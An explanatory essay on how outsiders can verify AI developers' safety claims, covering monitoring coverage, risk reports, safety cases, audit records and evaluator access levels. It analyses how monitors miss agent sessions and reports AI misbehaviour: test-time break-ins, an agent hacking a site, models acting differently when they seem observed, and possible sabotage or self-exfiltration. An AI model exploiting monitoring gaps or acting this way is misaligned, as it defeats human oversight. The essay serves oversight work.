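# Verifying AI Developers' Claims with Internal Documentation and External Access

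## Why documents and outside access are needed together

Developers of advanced AI make public statements about what their models can do, how well their safeguards work and whether they follow their own safety rules. Customers, insurers and governments act on these statements, mostly without being able to check them. Checking them requires both records that the developer kept while doing the work and a way for someone independent to check those records against the developer's models, systems and staff.

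AI developers use their own models inside the company, often as agents that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision. An agent may do something nobody wanted, so the developer sets up a monitor, typically a second model that reads the agent's activity and flags suspicious parts for a person to look at. Suppose the developer announces that "our monitoring covers almost all internal use". What would someone outside the company need in order to believe it?

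Suppose a company claims that its monitoring covers almost all AI agent sessions. To check this, an outside reader first needs a more exact claim. "Covers" might mean that the company stores a log of each session, that the monitor reads the log, or that a person reviews whatever the monitor flags, and these give very different amounts of protection. "Almost all" depends on which sessions are counted. If the monitoring system lists 10,000 sessions in a week and the monitor read 9,990 of them, coverage appears to be 99.9%. But the system cannot list sessions that never reached it. If the company's records of computing time point to 12,000 sessions, the true figure is about 83%. The reader therefore needs both sets of records and someone outside the company to compare them, preferably after starting a few agent sessions in little-used parts of the company's systems to see whether they appear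 in the records.

Those numbers are invented, but the same difficulty arises in practice. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report, a document that argues, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level. In it, Anthropic admitted that its monitoring did not cover all use of agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. A commentator at ai.rud.is (2026) noted that Anthropic described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Withholding these details is sensible, but it means the public knows that the weaknesses exist without knowing what they are.

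### Terms

A claim is a statement by a developer about a model, a safeguard or its own conduct that could turn out to be false. "We take safety seriously" hardly qualifies, but the monitoring sentence does once someone has specified the denominator. Internal documentation means the records a developer makes and keeps: test results, logs, decision records, incident reports, policies and risk reports. External access is whatever an outsider may query, inspect, read or ask to check a claim, and it ranges from typing questions into a public chatbot to reading source code and interviewing engineers. An evaluator is the person or body doing the checking. Documentation and access overlap a little, since reading a private document is a form of access, but a company may keep excellent logs and show them to nobody, or give an evaluator access and have no logs to show.

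An audit is an independent check of claims or practices against stated criteria, with a reported conclusion. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) divide the work into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about the amount of computing used in training, and evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it. The audits they propose for the most capable models do both and depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

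Companies also run internal audits, in which their own staff do the checking. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes these as reviews of source code, training data, model quality and compliance, done while a company is still considering whether to release a product. Developers can therefore still fix what the reviewers find. But outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, and companies rarely share the results. External audits, by firms, researchers, standards bodies, civil society groups or public authorities, are more credible. However, if the auditors arrive only after release, harm may spread before anyone acts on their findings.

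AI developers train models using data and computing power from suppliers. Downstream deployers (firms that use or build on another company's model) then put those models into products that affect people who may never have chosen to use AI. Because an error in a developer's claims can affect both deployers and these people, Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

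### Documents without access

If outsiders cannot check a developer's documents, the developer alone decides whether its model is safe to release, even though it wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe how this conflict of interest can pressure safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. The result can be unreliable even if nobody lies, because close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts and the people who built a system are not always the best at imagining how it will go wrong.

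Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provides a small example. In it, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey about how its models were used, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument using additional non-public material. It found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as negative. It also judged the survey too small, and its questions too coarse, to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

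METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, largely for reasons outside the report. It had tested the model itself, and there was no public sign that the model had automated a key field of research since its release. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A reader who trusted the report would therefore have reached the right conclusion from evidence that did not support it.

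The wording of the August report raised a different problem. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public sentence was defensible, but few readers would have guessed 1.97, the figure METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

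Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual reasons for not publishing everything: some information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues accept much of this and expect the private share to grow. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, where the public cannot test them, and may publish less about safeguards to avoid helping attackers break them. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) conceded that transparency alone is not enough, but valued it as a record for governments, evaluators and the public. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accordingly pairs regular risk reports with a published review by at least one independent evaluator. A company's plan for its own regulation deserves some suspicion, but this part would expose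 the company to more criticism.

Giving auditors documents in bulk does not solve the problem either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. Auditors, he said, "need access to people, primarily". In the monitoring example, an engineer might mention in thirty seconds that one team runs its agents on a separate cluster, which an auditor could fail to discover in a month of reading logs.

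### Access without documents

The reverse arrangement has been common in AI. An evaluator questions a finished model, often shortly before release, and reports how it behaved. This is a fair way to learn how a model responds to requests, but it can't establish whether the company's monitor covers every internal session, because that isn't a property of the model.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument at greater length. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. It also argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems such as an OpenAI agent's 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had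 an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to work inside AI companies at the time, but the argument still seems right.

A test can mislead even about the model's own behaviour. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. An evaluator who sees only test sessions cannot tell how far the results carry over to ordinary use, and logs of that use would at least provide a comparison.

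Evaluators also need to know exactly what they are testing. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black defendants high-risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score was about equally accurate for both groups. The two were testing different meanings of "fair", and Northpointe had made no prior statement that would have settled which one the software was supposed to meet.

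In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) finds much the same gap in AI companies' current claims about loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human direction. Cotra, who works at METR, calls these claims "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly.

An evaluator without documents also cannot know what the company left out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with this limitation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before answering, and a good deal of private information. But each company could withdraw silently before approving any of that information for publication. Each could also redact any information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly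 relevant to its conclusions. METR stood by its findings but wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". With a dated inventory of a company's models, logs and incident reports, an evaluator could ask for a missing item by name and say publicly if the company refused, although the inventory would not force the company to hand it over.

Cotra's essay raises a more basic objection to verification. Testing companies' present claims may be a waste of effort, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape control. The essay argues that the field needs far more evidence, from investigators who form their own hypotheses and publish as much of the underlying data as they can. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by contrast, bases its whole design on verifying or falsifying developers' safety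 claims.

Whether a claim-by-claim audit or Cotra's open-ended investigation works better depends on how good the developer's claims are, which varies. A coverage figure for monitoring is worth testing today. A claim such as "Our model would never try to subvert its overseers" may not be testable yet in any form that would satisfy a sceptic, so Cotra's approach looks better for claims of that kind. But an open-ended investigation needs the developer's logs and staff at least as much as a claim-by-claim audit does, so Cotra's objection doesn't undermine the case for combining records with access.

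### How the two halves came together

Early proposals mostly addressed documentation and outside access separately. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model and state its intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. A model card gives outsiders specific claims but no way to check them. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues published a five-stage framework for internal audits, from scoping the review to reflecting on the results, with documents to produce along the way. They chose internal auditors partly because outsiders could seldom access training data and other material that companies treat as trade secrets.

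Also in 2020, Miles Brundage and many co-authors asked how developers could make claims that others could verify. Their proposals combined records with outside scrutiny, and included third-party audits, shared records of incidents, audit trails for AI systems and more exact measurement of computing use. Practice lagged behind, and in 2025 Verma and colleagues wrote that many developers still considered documentation time-consuming, optional and unnecessary.

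Outside testing of the most capable models developed alongside this. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports, starting with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and running to September 2026, twelve of them in partnership with the developer. By then evaluators were also reading companies' internal documents. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In October 2026, after signing a White House accord on outside evaluation, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. METR published the first results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but most of the evidence it had found most informative was redacted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*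 followed on November 16 and named Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part as six people inside OpenAI for four months, under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both judged that the pilot fell short of that.

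## Writing claims and keeping records that an outsider can check

Developers often make claims that nobody could check as written, however much access an evaluator has. For example, "Our model is safe to deploy" doesn't specify a version, a period or a level of harm, so no log or test result could contradict it.

### From an assurance to a claim

A developer could repair the monitoring claim from the previous section, "our monitoring covers almost all internal use", by writing something like this:

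> In September 2026, our monitor read the complete transcripts of at least 99% of the agent sessions that staff ran with version 3 of Model X on any of our computing clusters, each within a day of the session ending.

The sentence is invented and awkward, but an outsider could show it to be false. If the company's computing records contain 12,000 such sessions, the claim is true only if the monitor read at least 11,880 of them in time.

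The version matters because companies change both a model and the software around it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a draft documentation template from NIST, the American standards agency, covers only datasets and models. A company could fill it in accurately and remove the agent's approval step the next day. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) points out that outsiders also cannot confirm that the system a company assessed is the one they are using. For operating systems, Tang writes, each component normally gets a hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file.

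It is easy to get wrong which cases a claim covers. Anthropic first deployed models with filters to stop them from helping build biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on its chats with contractors, which numbered 133 million according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems, but there was also a fourth incident. In a follow-up letter to the disclosure, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which period, models and types of test those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no other incidents.

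A company needs to set the threshold and the test for failure before anyone counts. Otherwise, if it claims "almost all" and finds 94% coverage, it may then define "almost all" as 90%.

Zhao calls a claim about an AI agent auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim must also name who writes each record, and an outsider must be able to obtain the records. The scheme adapts ISAE 3000, an international standard for accountants who check statements other than financial accounts. Before accepting a job under this standard, an accountant asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained.

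An auditor can then find that the records support the claim, that they contradict it, or that the claim is undecidable, in which case the auditor names the missing record. "Undecidable" is a useful verdict because an auditor who must choose between pass and fail will be tempted to treat a missing log as a pass.

### An email without a grant

Zhao works through one claim in detail, using records made up for teaching. A firm has an agent that reads the documents in one folder, summarises them and emails them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". That short sentence has at least five parts, and different records bear on them:

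- *An email went to an outside address.* Every outgoing email must pass through the firm's mail gateway, which logs the recipient and the time and computes a hash of any attachment.
- *The agent sent it.* The agent keeps its own log of what it sent. The gateway logs the account, but a person may have used the same account.
- *A permission covered it.* An authorization server issues permissions, called grants, and logs the recipient and attachment that each one covers.
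- *A person approved that permission before the email went out.* The authorization server also logs which user's account gave the approval, and when.
- *The person understood what they were approving.* No record settles this.

The auditable version of the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, each such email must fall within a grant that names its recipient and its attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand. This claim is narrower than the firm's public one because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient. Neither limit is unreasonable, but a customer would not have guessed them from the public claim.

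One email in the example passes easily. The authorization server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, and the recipient and hash match in all the records. On March 6, the agent emailed an attachment to press@example.net. The gateway logged the delivery, and the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface under a user's name, but the authorization server has no grant covering the email.

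If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, this one email contradicts the claim for the whole of March. The firm might object that somebody clicked "yes", but the only evidence of that is an entry written by the software under examination, and P-7 requires a grant. A draft internet standard on agent identity, which Zhao uses throughout, likewise says that confirmations of this kind "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The auditor can conclude only that the firm broke the rule it said it followed, not that the user did not want to send the email.

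The records are not enough to judge two other emails in the example. For the first, the agent's log lists no grant, and the firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake, although losing the log is itself a failure. The second email appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's. The agent may have sent it by a route that isn't logged, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have been using the account.

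A single email without a grant contradicts the claim, whereas supporting it requires a matching grant for every delivery in the month. Zhao proves that the agent's own log could never provide that support. The log could be identical in two versions of March. In one, every email had a grant. In the other, the agent also sent an email without a grant and left it out of the log. An auditor who reads only that log must give the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in one, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

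A signature shows that nobody has altered the log's entries since someone signed them. A hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, exposes later edits if an outside party holds a copy of one of the hashes. Neither reveals an event that nobody wrote down. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

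The proof assumes that the outside record is accurate and that the team running the agent cannot control it, and Zhao has not tried the method on a real company. But the central advice, to have a second system write a second record of any action that matters, seems sound. In the monitoring example, the records of computing time serve as the second record.

### Risk reports and safety cases

No set of logs could settle a claim as broad as "the risk of catastrophe from our models is low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides that claim into smaller, numbered ones.

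The longest argument concerns misalignment, which Anthropic defines roughly as processing inside a model that could affect its output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model. Anthropic names the models covered (Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2), the date the evidence runs to (July 15, 2026) and eight pathways to disaster, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. It then distinguishes three kinds of misalignment: the kind it already knows about, an unknown kind that would appear across a broad range of situations ("pervasive"), and an unknown kind that would appear only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). For each kind,

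expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Adding up the three products gives the risk from the eight pathways. This is true by definition, so the argument depends on the nine numbers. Anthropic does not estimate them precisely. Instead, it argues that enough of them are small:

| Claim | What Anthropic asserts |
|---|---|
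| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight deliberately |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the known and context-dependent kinds |
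| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent it from the pervasive kind |
| 7 | The eight pathways cover the threats well enough |
| 8 | The risk that somebody misaligned a model on purpose is low |

Claim 1 is not a separate term in the formula, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic acknowledges many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 failed. Anthropic often argues that it looked for a problem and did not find one, which is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden the problem.

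Several claims have numbered sub-claims. Claim 3 has four, which rest on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the training that the current models received, and tests of those models. Claim 5 is divided by circumstance. Its first part, 5.1, covers reversible harm from use inside the company. The argument is that a model would have to try many times to do serious damage, a monitor would be watching during many of those attempts and would flag at least one, and staff would then step in.

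The share of sessions the monitor reads is therefore a premise in an argument about catastrophe. Suppose it reads 83% of sessions and catches every attempt in them, and the model makes five attempts in sessions picked at random. The chance that the monitor misses all five is 0.17 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 7,000. But if the unread sessions all belong to one team and the model is working for that team, the monitor misses every attempt. So an outsider needs to know which sessions the monitor did not read, as well as how many.

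Numbering the claims lets critics say exactly where they disagree. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but rejects Claim 6, because he thinks a company is unlikely to have guarded against a pervasive problem it never detected. Evaluators can also respond claim by claim, although numbering gives them no extra evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based solely on the company's internal version.

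By Zhao's standard, most of the eight claims are not auditable. "Low" and "somewhat likely" come with no rule for deciding when they are false, so two people could accept the same evidence and still disagree. This is hard to avoid when the subject is a catastrophe that has not happened. But a developer can still state the factual premises behind these claims, such as monitoring coverage, in a form an outsider can check.

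A safety case is a closely related document. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as organised arguments, built to stand up to challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. A risk report gives a company's view of its risks at a certain date, whereas a safety case has to justify a particular step, such as releasing a model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to judge compliance with future rules.

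In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation well before release. They would need it before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation. By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release.

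Engineers start a safety case by drawing a boundary around the system, and they also state the conditions under which they expect people to use it. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in safety assurance, explains that engineers overlook risks they are responsible for if the boundary is too tight, and have to answer for things they cannot control if it is too wide. Long argues that engineers run into unsolved scientific problems when they try to apply these methods to highly capable AI. A written boundary still helps an outsider, who can ask why it excludes the contractor platform or the test environment.

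### Which records to keep

A reviewer who wants to test the premises of a risk report or a safety case needs the records they are based on. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the material an auditor might want into four kinds: structural (policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and the designs of safeguards), operational (interviews, incident records and test outputs) and technical (logs, code and monitoring systems). Policies and designs show what a company intended, so an auditor also needs operational and technical records to learn what happened. Staff have to create many of these records while the work is going on.

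| Stage | Record | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Dated settings for each run, with the data sources, code version and a hash of the resulting model | How the company made a particular model | That there were no unrecorded runs |
| Training | Transcripts of the model's attempts at training tasks, with any warnings from monitors | How the model behaved on those tasks | How it behaves elsewhere |
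| Evaluation | A test plan with a pass mark, dated before the test | Whether the company moved the pass mark afterwards | That the pass mark was sensible |
| Evaluation | Every transcript and score, including failed and abandoned runs, with the versions of the model, test and tools | Whether the published result follows from the data | That the result carries over to ordinary use |
| Decision to deploy | The evidence as the decision-makers saw it, any objections and conditions, and who decided and when | Whether the company followed its own procedure and who knew of a problem | What people said off the record, or that the decision was right |
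| Operation | Agents' activity logs, with a second record from a system that their team does not control | What agents did, and how much the first log missed | That nothing bypassed both systems |
| Operation | Dated changes to monitors, permissions and approval steps | Which safeguards were switched on at a given time | That they worked |
| Incidents | A report opened on discovery, with the original logs and every later correction | When the company knew and what it did next | How many incidents nobody noticed |

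The law requires some of these records, but a developer that wants outsiders to believe its claims will probably need to keep more.

A benchmark that Zhao helped to build shows the value of keeping full evaluation results rather than one final score. It scores methods for spotting AI agents whose settings give them more privileges than their task needs, using 1,187 configurations from six sources. One combination of five rules scored 0.654 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The combination's results ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on the source, and on two sources it did slightly worse than flagging everything. On another source, a rule that looked only at the order of declarations scored 1.000 because of how the test data had been put together. If a company published only the 0.654, the number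 would be true, but a buyer could learn very little from it.

An auditor also has to be able to match records with one another. In the email example, this is possible because the logs contain the same recipient and hash, and an identifier for each email. For the email whose server log the firm lost, the agent had not recorded an identifier either. Another common gap is a log entry that contains the type of action but not its details. The draft standard on agent identity lists seven fields that every audit record must have, but the recipient of an email is not among them, so a record with only those fields would show that an agent had sent an email but not to whom.

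Companies do not have to keep everything forever. The logs contain staff and customer data, so Zhao recommends that the second record hold only the fields the verdict needs, with limits on who can read it and for how long. A company that works out its claims first will know which fields to include.

### What an internal audit team adds

Someone has to check regularly that these records exist and match. An internal audit function can do this. It is more permanent than the pre-release internal audits mentioned in the previous section, with a team that examines the company's governance, risk management and safeguards and reports directly to the board. Listed companies and banks routinely have one, and the profession dates from the 1930s. Reporting to the board matters because a safety team that reports to the head of research may have to criticise the person who sets its budget.

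Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Audits of the model check whether tests of dangerous abilities are sound and whether filters block what they should. Audits of the surrounding systems cover access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. Audits of governance cover who may approve a release, who can overrule them and whether warnings reach the board. Findings about models are the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around the safeguards. Logging systems change more slowly, and decision-making structures more slowly still.

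This suggests dividing the work between an internal team and outside evaluators. AI companies already hire outsiders to test models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking the companies' wider governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. An internal team could compare the monitor's session count with the computing records every month, ask the engineers about odd gaps, and check whether last quarter's fix worked. Outside evaluators who visit once or twice a year would struggle to do this, especially since major model releases are about 110 days apart, according to Gomez and colleagues.

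Internal auditors can also see sensitive material with less risk of a leak. A company may staff the audit team entirely from inside, hire an outside firm for the whole job, or appoint its own chief audit executive and bring in specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the last approach because the executive can decide which specialist sees what. But the team looks less independent the more the company relies on its own employees.

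Outsiders have good reason to discount the internal audit team's word. The company pays the auditors, and the board that receives their reports has an interest in the company's success and may never publish those reports. Gomez and colleagues also cite a concern from Jonas Schuett, an early advocate of internal audit in AI, that real independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

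In Zhao's email example, other teams in the firm run the gateway and the authorization server, so the agent's team cannot quietly change the logs from those systems. That is enough for a manager who distrusts the agent's team, but not for a customer who distrusts the firm, because the executives are in charge of all the teams. Internal auditors have the same limitation, since they can be independent of the engineers they examine but not of the company.

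Internal auditors can still save an external evaluator work. If they have already reconciled a year of logs, the evaluator can recheck a random sample rather than start again. A company can also deposit a hash of its logs with an outside party every day. This would make it hard to rewrite old entries unnoticed after an incident, but it wouldn't reveal events that were never logged.

### Records or paperwork

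Many developers regard documentation as a chore, but a more serious objection is that staff who know reviewers will read a document may write it to please them. The company then accumulates well-organised files that describe an ideal version of its work, and outsiders approve them.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a version of this argument about proposals to halt a company's development whenever outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Safety cases will therefore rest on "unprincipled judgements", and companies under strong pressure to keep going will continue to do dangerous things "but now with a stamp of approval".

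This is a strong objection to relying on the argument in a safety case, but a weaker one to keeping the underlying records. Staff write a summary after they know how things turned out and what the reader hopes to see, and they can leave out whatever does not fit without lying. A system writes its logs as events happen. To make them look better afterward, someone would have to alter a large number of entries and make them agree with records that other teams hold, which is much more work than wording a summary favorably. Messages and meeting notes are less reliable than logs, but the people who wrote them did not know which details would matter later.

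Anthropic's break-in incidents offer modest support for keeping raw material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff came across the transcripts containing the fourth incident, which the company's first search had missed, while gathering material to share with METR. If Anthropic had kept only the results of that search, the total would presumably still be three. METR had access to more than the published summary, so it could find that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative.

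Working records can have the same problem. An engineer who expects an auditor to read the team's messages may ask awkward questions by phone instead, and whoever designs a logging system decides what it leaves out. Reviewers also cannot read everything, so they need summaries to help them find the relevant records. Zhao advises operators to write each public claim in auditable form before publishing it and to keep the completed worksheet with the claim. The worksheet lists the records, who writes them and what questions they leave open, so a reviewer who doubts the claim knows which log to request.

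## Choosing the access that each kind of claim needs

A reviewer who knows which log to request still needs the company's permission to read it, and many claims need evidence other than logs. "The model cannot carry out a cyberattack on its own" and "our safety committee approved the release before launch" are both specific enough to check, but they require different kinds of access. An evaluator has to test the model to check the first claim, because the committee's minutes are a poor guide to what the model can do when someone tries hard to draw out its abilities. Those tests would reveal nothing about whether the committee approved the release.

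There is no settled way to match access to claims. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on the protocols or scope of external assessments and calls the depth of access a central difficulty. A sensible starting point is the least access that could show each kind of claim to be false:

| Kind of claim | Example | Least access that could test it | What the access must reveal |
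|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | "The model cannot carry out a cyberattack on its own" | Queries to the exact version in question, with refusals and filters switched off | The most the model can do when a skilled person tries hard |
| Whether a safeguard works in operation | "Our monitor reads 99% of agent sessions" | The running safeguard, its settings and logs, and permission to start test sessions | How much real activity reaches the safeguard, what it catches and what staff do about alerts |
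| Whether the company followed its own rules | "The safety committee approved the release before launch" | Dated decision records and interviews with the people involved | What the rule required at the time, and who did what and when |
| What went into training | "We removed virology papers from the training data" | Searches of the training data, with records that tie the data to the finished model | The data itself rather than a description of it |
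| That something did not happen | "We trained no other model of this size" | A full account of the company's computing, from records that the team concerned does not control | Everything within a stated boundary, so that a missing item would leave a gap |

A tester can disprove the cyberattack claim just by typing prompts, since one successful attack is enough. A thousand failed attempts support the claim only weakly, because the tester may not have found the right approach. An evaluator who hopes to support such a claim will therefore want more than the minimum access.

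### Seeing inside the model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the input passes through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The last step gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which the software converts into a probability. These calculations use the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only the text. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers, such as the probabilities. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect all the numbers and change the model.

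Even black-box access can be much better than what a customer gets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes in black-box access versions of the model saved during training, the model's raw reasoning, a version that the developer never trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to turn safety filters off. A customer who asks the finished product how to make a nerve agent and gets a refusal can't tell whether the model could have answered.

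Cen and Alur (2024) argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which provides evidence about the particular system, works for any kind of model and is less risky for the company than deeper access. They also wrote that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. That now looks too optimistic, given Transluce's finding that models answer a little more cautiously when the user seems to work at an AI lab.

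Earlier in 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, had argued that the minimum is not enough. Charnock and colleagues, who build on that work, point out that an evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends on the evaluator's skill at prompting. They cite Casper and colleagues for the finding that black-box methods are unreliable at detecting jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never use it.

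Grey-box access helps with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities could submit the dangerous answer, look up the probability of each token in it and multiply them. This gives the chance of that exact wording without sampling, but the evaluator has to think of the wording first. Charnock and colleagues also count some fine-tuning as grey-box access. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which can bring out abilities that safety training had hidden but not removed.

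White-box access adds gradients, which measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. An evaluator can use them to search systematically for an input that defeats a safeguard. The evaluator can also alter activations while the model runs, to see what effect they have. The company can allow all of this without handing over the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights.

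These labels are not fully standardised. Charnock and colleagues class logits as grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues put them with black-box queries in their lowest assurance level. An access agreement should therefore list what the evaluator will get instead of relying on a label such as "grey-box".

### What the extra access is worth

Experimental evidence on how much deeper access helps is mixed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a 2025 exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. It also cites a comparison of lie detectors in which the white-box versions beat the black-box ones only weakly.

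Goyal and colleagues then ran a more systematic test. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied each probe's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the model it could see.

In one task, the probes estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the claim is about the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

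In another task, the developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's answer to a different input. Probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they had. They did better when they could see the logits, and better still when they could see some of the model's inner layers. A company can easily swap one answer for another, but faking all the activations that lead up to the answer would be harder.

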